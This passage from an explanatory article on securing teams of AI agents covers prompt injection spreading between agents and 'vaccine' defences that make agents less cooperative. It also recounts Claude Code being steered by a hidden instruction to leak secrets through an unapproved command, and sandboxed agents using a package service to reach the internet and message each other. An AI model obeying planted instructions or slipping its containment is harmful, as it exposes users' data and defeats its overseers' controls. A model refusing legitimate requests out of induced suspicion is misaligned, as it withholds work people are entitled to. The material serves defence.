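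The mathematical guarantee concerns similarity in meaning, which may not be enough for an invoice. Two sentences that differ only in one digit of an account number can be almost identical by this measure. The rule also can't help if all the agents have read the same forged page. It requires several agents for every subtask, so using it in the office assistant would mean paying for several file readers to look up one hotel rate.

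### The multi-agent security tax

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, studied whether agents can be made more resistant to attack without making them worse at collaborating. In their simulations, the attacker controlled one agent and used it to spread malicious instructions to the others. The study tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two kinds of "vaccine". A vaccine is a false memory, added to an agent's history, of having received a malicious request and handled it safely.

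These defences reduced both the spread of malicious instructions and how often agents carried them out, but they also tended to make the agents less cooperative, which is the "tax" in the title. The same could plausibly happen with the office assistant. If the file reader remembers turning down strange requests, it may also hesitate when the orchestrator has a good reason to ask for an unusual file. The effect is probably larger or smaller in current models, which may be better at telling an unusual request from a malicious one.

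The term suits defences that make agents generally more suspicious. It fits CaMeL less well, because a CaMeL agent can remain willing to cooperate and still fail because its plan doesn't include a necessary step. A developer who measures only how willingly the agents work together would miss these failures.

### Why blocking one route isn't enough

Even if ControlValve reliably stops the orchestrator from passing a web page's suggestions to the code runner, the web reader can still write to the shared notes, and the software may load those notes into the code runner's prompt for its next legitimate job. An attacker could also use an email attachment or a misleading tool description. If each route works 30% of the time and the attacker can choose freely, an attack still succeeds 30% of the time after one route is blocked.

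Yang and colleagues therefore want evidence that no other route leads to the same harm before they accept that blocking one step of an attack has made a team safe. Ruling out every other route is difficult even for experienced companies. Anthropic's Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for one that tests a connection. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an instruction hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use that command to send out secrets as part of the address it looked up.

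OpenAI's agents found a similar gap before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They worked in separate sandboxes with restricted internet access, but they could all use a service for downloading software packages. With direct connections closed, the agents used this service to make internet requests and leave messages for one another.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* disagrees that capable agents will always escape containment. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and checking every action from outside the model. It argues that people can read and analyse explicit rules, and that tightening a correctly enforced rule never permits something it used to forbid. These are advantages over training a model, which may fix one weakness and create another. They allow developers to improve containment, but don't guarantee that developers will find every gap before the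 agents do.

Official guidance also gives reasons to expect some attacks to get through. Protecting messages addresses only one of the risks on OWASP's list. And if David C is right to doubt that prompt injection can be fully mitigated, a developer should decide in advance what an agent can damage once it obeys a planted instruction.

### Recovering after an attack

Stopping an attack from spreading doesn't undo what it has already done. If a false address came from the trade fair's page and entered the shared notes last week, blocking the page now wouldn't remove the note or any summaries based on it, and it wouldn't recall any emails the team has already sent to that address.

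The malicious text may also have given someone access that remains after the text is deleted. If a program on the employee's computer copied the key to her email account, deleting the program wouldn't invalidate the key. According to Yang and colleagues, a team has to recover by finding everything derived from the original text, withdrawing any access that other agents or programs have inherited, repairing the stored information, and checking that the property it wanted to protect holds again.

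Restoring last week's copy of the notes is the simplest repair, but it also deletes every correct note made since then. Deleting only the affected notes preserves more of the work, but requires a complete record of where each note came from. For data that is easy to collect again, such as ticket prices, restoring the old copy is probably better. For a month of correspondence, the employee may prefer to check the doubtful entries herself.

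She can't recall the emails. She can only tell finance not to pay into the account, and ask the stranger to delete the budget.
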